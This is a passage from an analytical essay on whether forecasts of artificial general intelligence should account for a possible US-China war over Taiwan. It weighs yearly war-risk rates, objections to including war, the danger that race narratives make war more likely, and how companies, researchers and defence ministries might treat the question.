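Sarma and colleagues mention a Taiwan crisis only as an analogy for AGI, which doesn't imply that an AGI forecast should include one. Their analysis largely assumes that current investment and progress will continue. They say a long stagnation could come from technical limits, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. They don't list war, although a war over Taiwan would cause the worst compute bottleneck the industry has seen.

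They also warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. The same reasoning would put a pandemic, a solar storm and a financial collapse at the centre of every AI forecast. Forecasters can't choose which events to include by severity alone, so they also need to ask whether including an event would change what anyone does.

### The case against

People who expect AGI soon have the best reason to give war a small place, because there is little time for an outside war to happen first. The chance of at least one war depends on the hazard rate and the length of the forecast:

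| Yearly hazard | Over two years | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |

Whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters a lot in deciding whether war should be central to a forecast. If the risk of war is 5 percent a year, the three extra years add about 14 percentage points to the chance of one. Sarma and colleagues think the difference matters little to most decision-makers, since both dates are far earlier than forecasters expected five years ago.

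Some of these wars would also come too late to delay AGI. If war has a 5 percent chance of starting each year, the chance of one within ten years is 40 percent. If AGI also has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance of a war starting before AGI in that period is only 27 percent.

However, a short timeline reduces only the risk of a war with causes unrelated to AI. It may increase the risk of a preventive war. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* illustrates this by asking what Russia would do if it had no nuclear weapons and learned that America would have them the following year. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 can therefore leave out a war over Taiwanese elections more safely than a war over data centres.

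Another objection is that war forecasts are too poor to be worth adding, since experts have a weak record on such questions. A good forecast would also have to cover a lot, as the comments on Sosis's post show. One commenter asked whether Taiwan, which had a secret nuclear weapons programme until the late 1980s, could build a bomb in time to deter an invasion. Another replied that trying to build one would probably cause the war. Others argued about whether cheap drones had made invasions hopeless. Few AI forecasters are qualified to settle these questions, and Sosis admits to being neither a China expert nor an experienced forecaster.

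Leaving war out, though, has the same effect on the forecast date as setting the hazard of war to zero. If the true hazard is 5 percent a year, any estimate between zero and 10 percent is closer to the truth than zero is. The objection is stronger if the true figure is nearer the 1 percent that Taiwan's history alone suggests, because a forecaster who used 5 percent would then be further from the truth than one who ignored war.

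Forecasts of AGI have no better record than forecasts of war. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Sarma and colleagues rate specific AGI dates among the least reliable signals available. A forecaster who publishes such a date would be inconsistent to reject an estimate of war for being too uncertain.

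The objection does give forecasters a good reason to keep the two estimates separate. In the worked example, raising the hazard from 2 to 10 percent after an alarming week in the Taiwan Strait would move the median date of AGI back by a year, even though nothing about AI had changed. If the forecaster publishes the war estimate separately, readers can see where the change came from and ignore it if they disagree.

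Attention to war might also distract readers from other risks. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique of the AI 2027 scenario, argues that the scenario's "techno-thriller content" about an arms race with China overwhelms its message about AI safety. The critic thinks only readers who already care a lot about safety would see it as the most important part of the story. This is one reader's impression, but it is plausible, since an invasion is much easier to picture than a model with subtly wrong goals. Readers may also overlook domestic politics, because elections and new laws can seem dull next to a great-power war, even though they are far more likely.

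How serious this problem is depends on how the forecast includes war. A line giving the yearly chance of war and the delay it would likely cause would take an afternoon to write and wouldn't overwhelm the rest of the forecast. A long war story might take months to write, and many readers would remember little else. Studying war can also improve forecasts of domestic politics, because a government is much more likely to take over its AI companies during a war than in peacetime.

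### Stories that encourage a race

The most serious objection to building a forecast around war is that the forecast could make war more likely. In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is yet racing, because it makes cooperation and careful discussion harder. If the talk starts a real race, competitors may neglect safety. They proposed instead describing AI as a shared priority for the good of the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence.

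Stories about war could have a similar effect. One reader of *AI 2027* concluded that if the Chinese government believed the scenario, it should probably blockade Taiwan at once, since nothing else would equalise access to chips so quickly. *AI 2027* warns against racing, but a government can conclude from the same facts about compute that it is running out of time.

Some past forecasts have changed what they described. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip. Chipmakers then used it to plan, and each feared falling behind if it missed the target. Haydn Belfield's essay "Are You Really in a Race?" (2022) gives a military example. In the late 1950s many American analysts believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in long-range missiles. One of them, Daniel Ellsberg, learned in 1961 that the Soviet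 Union had four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false forecast can't explain the whole build-up, since the government learned the truth early in it, but it helped create the political support for more missiles.

The evidence that AI forecasts have changed policy is weaker. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The timing suggests a link, but the commission may have got the idea elsewhere, and its recommendation was not itself a change in policy. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the dangers of racing to build AI. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control,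 Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. We can't tell whether the scenario gave him that worry, strengthened it or made no difference.

Officials may pay forecasts little attention. Sarma and colleagues say decision-makers have tended to underuse them, and that AI systems have passed a series of remarkable milestones, none of which caused a dramatic change in policy. Stories of war can also encourage restraint. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union eliminating a class of missiles, though he had many other reasons to do so.

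On this evidence, the risk of encouraging a race is a reason to present war carefully in a forecast, not to hide it. A table that gives war a 5 percent chance each year is unlikely to frighten a government into attacking, but a vivid story in which the side that hesitates loses everything might. A writer can reduce the danger by showing what each government wrongly believes about the other and by including a branch in which they avoid the war.

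### Choosing a treatment

| Treatment | When to use it | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude war and say so | The forecast covers about two years, and its readers have no decision that depends on war | A forecast labelled as assuming no war |
| Estimate war separately | The forecast covers more than a few years, and readers mainly want a date | The no-war forecast, a yearly chance of war and a likely delay |
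| Add a war branch | War would change who leads in AI, whether states cooperate or what readers should do | A short account of AI development after a war, with a probability |
| Build the forecast around war | Readers are responsible for preventing, fighting or surviving a war | Several wars with different causes and different levels of AI |

Forecasters can start at the top of the table and move down only when they have a reason to, such as a large effect on the forecast. If a war has a 10 percent chance of happening over two years and would lower the chance of some AI milestone by 15 percentage points, leaving it out shifts the forecast by 1.5 points, which is well within the uncertainty of any AI forecasting model. If the war has a 40 percent chance over ten years and would cause the same drop, the shift is 6 points, which is large enough to report.

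The other reason to make war central is that readers would act differently. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes the wars in Ukraine and Iran merging with one over Taiwan. Yet its writer's approach to AI safety is to solve technical problems in public, so that developers in any country can use the solutions. That plan makes sense whether or not the war happens, so a forecast meant only to guide it wouldn't need a war branch. A researcher whose plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China does need one, because a war could make the plan useless.

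An AI company that wants to know what its models will be able to do in two years can exclude war from its forecast and say that it has done so. If the chance of war is 5 percent a year, the chance over two years is about 10 percent, and probably less if US officials are right that an invasion before 2028 is unlikely. If war did break out, the company's existing chips would keep running, and a war late in the period would hardly affect the result.

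The same company should account for war when it buys chips. Suppose it could arrange a reserve supply for $60 million that would save it $1 billion if a war stopped deliveries. At an annual hazard of 5 percent, the reserve would save about $100 million on average over two years, so the company should pay for it. At 2 percent, it would save only about $40 million. The company breaks even at about 3 percent, so it only needs to judge whether the hazard is above or below that level.

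A forecast of AGI over the next ten years needs a separate estimate of the chance of war and a short scenario in which war happens. Annual hazards between 2 and 10 percent give a chance of war between 18 and 65 percent over the decade, which is too wide a range to combine into one date. The forecaster should publish the no-war forecast first, then show how the low and high hazards change it. The war scenario can cover details that a date doesn't, such as who has the most compute after the war and whether the two governments are still talking.

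War should be central to this forecast only if AGI looks very distant. In the earlier example, AGI came first or no war happened in 73 percent of futures, so those futures deserve most of the pages. For someone who expects AGI in 20 years, an annual hazard of 5 percent gives a 64 percent chance of war by then, and a forecast that assumed peace would describe a minority of futures. A constant hazard is doubtful over so long a period, but the forecaster would still need a good reason to give war a minor role.

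A defence ministry should build its scenarios around war and vary AI progress within them. It needs at least one scenario in which war starts over Taiwan's status and one in which it starts over AI, because the warning signs would differ. It should also vary how good each side's military AI is. Ratner thinks the war in Iran has shown China that the United States is "way far ahead" in bringing AI into warfare. A ministry that plans for the 2030s on the assumption that this lead will last is making an AI forecast, and it should test what happens if that forecast is wrong.

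A ministry's policies can also change the chance of war, so it needs a separate estimate for each policy it is considering. Brookings (2026) puts the American military budget at about $1 trillion, much of it directed at China, and warns that if Washington spent more, Beijing could do the same and start an arms race that made war more likely. Suppose extra spending would lower the annual chance of war from 5 to 4 percent if China didn't respond, but raise it to 6 percent if China did. The spending would reduce the risk only if the chance of a Chinese response were below 50 percent. Even if a response were more likely than that, the spending might still be worthwhile if it made defeat much less likely, so the ministry has to forecast the outcome of a war as well as its probability.
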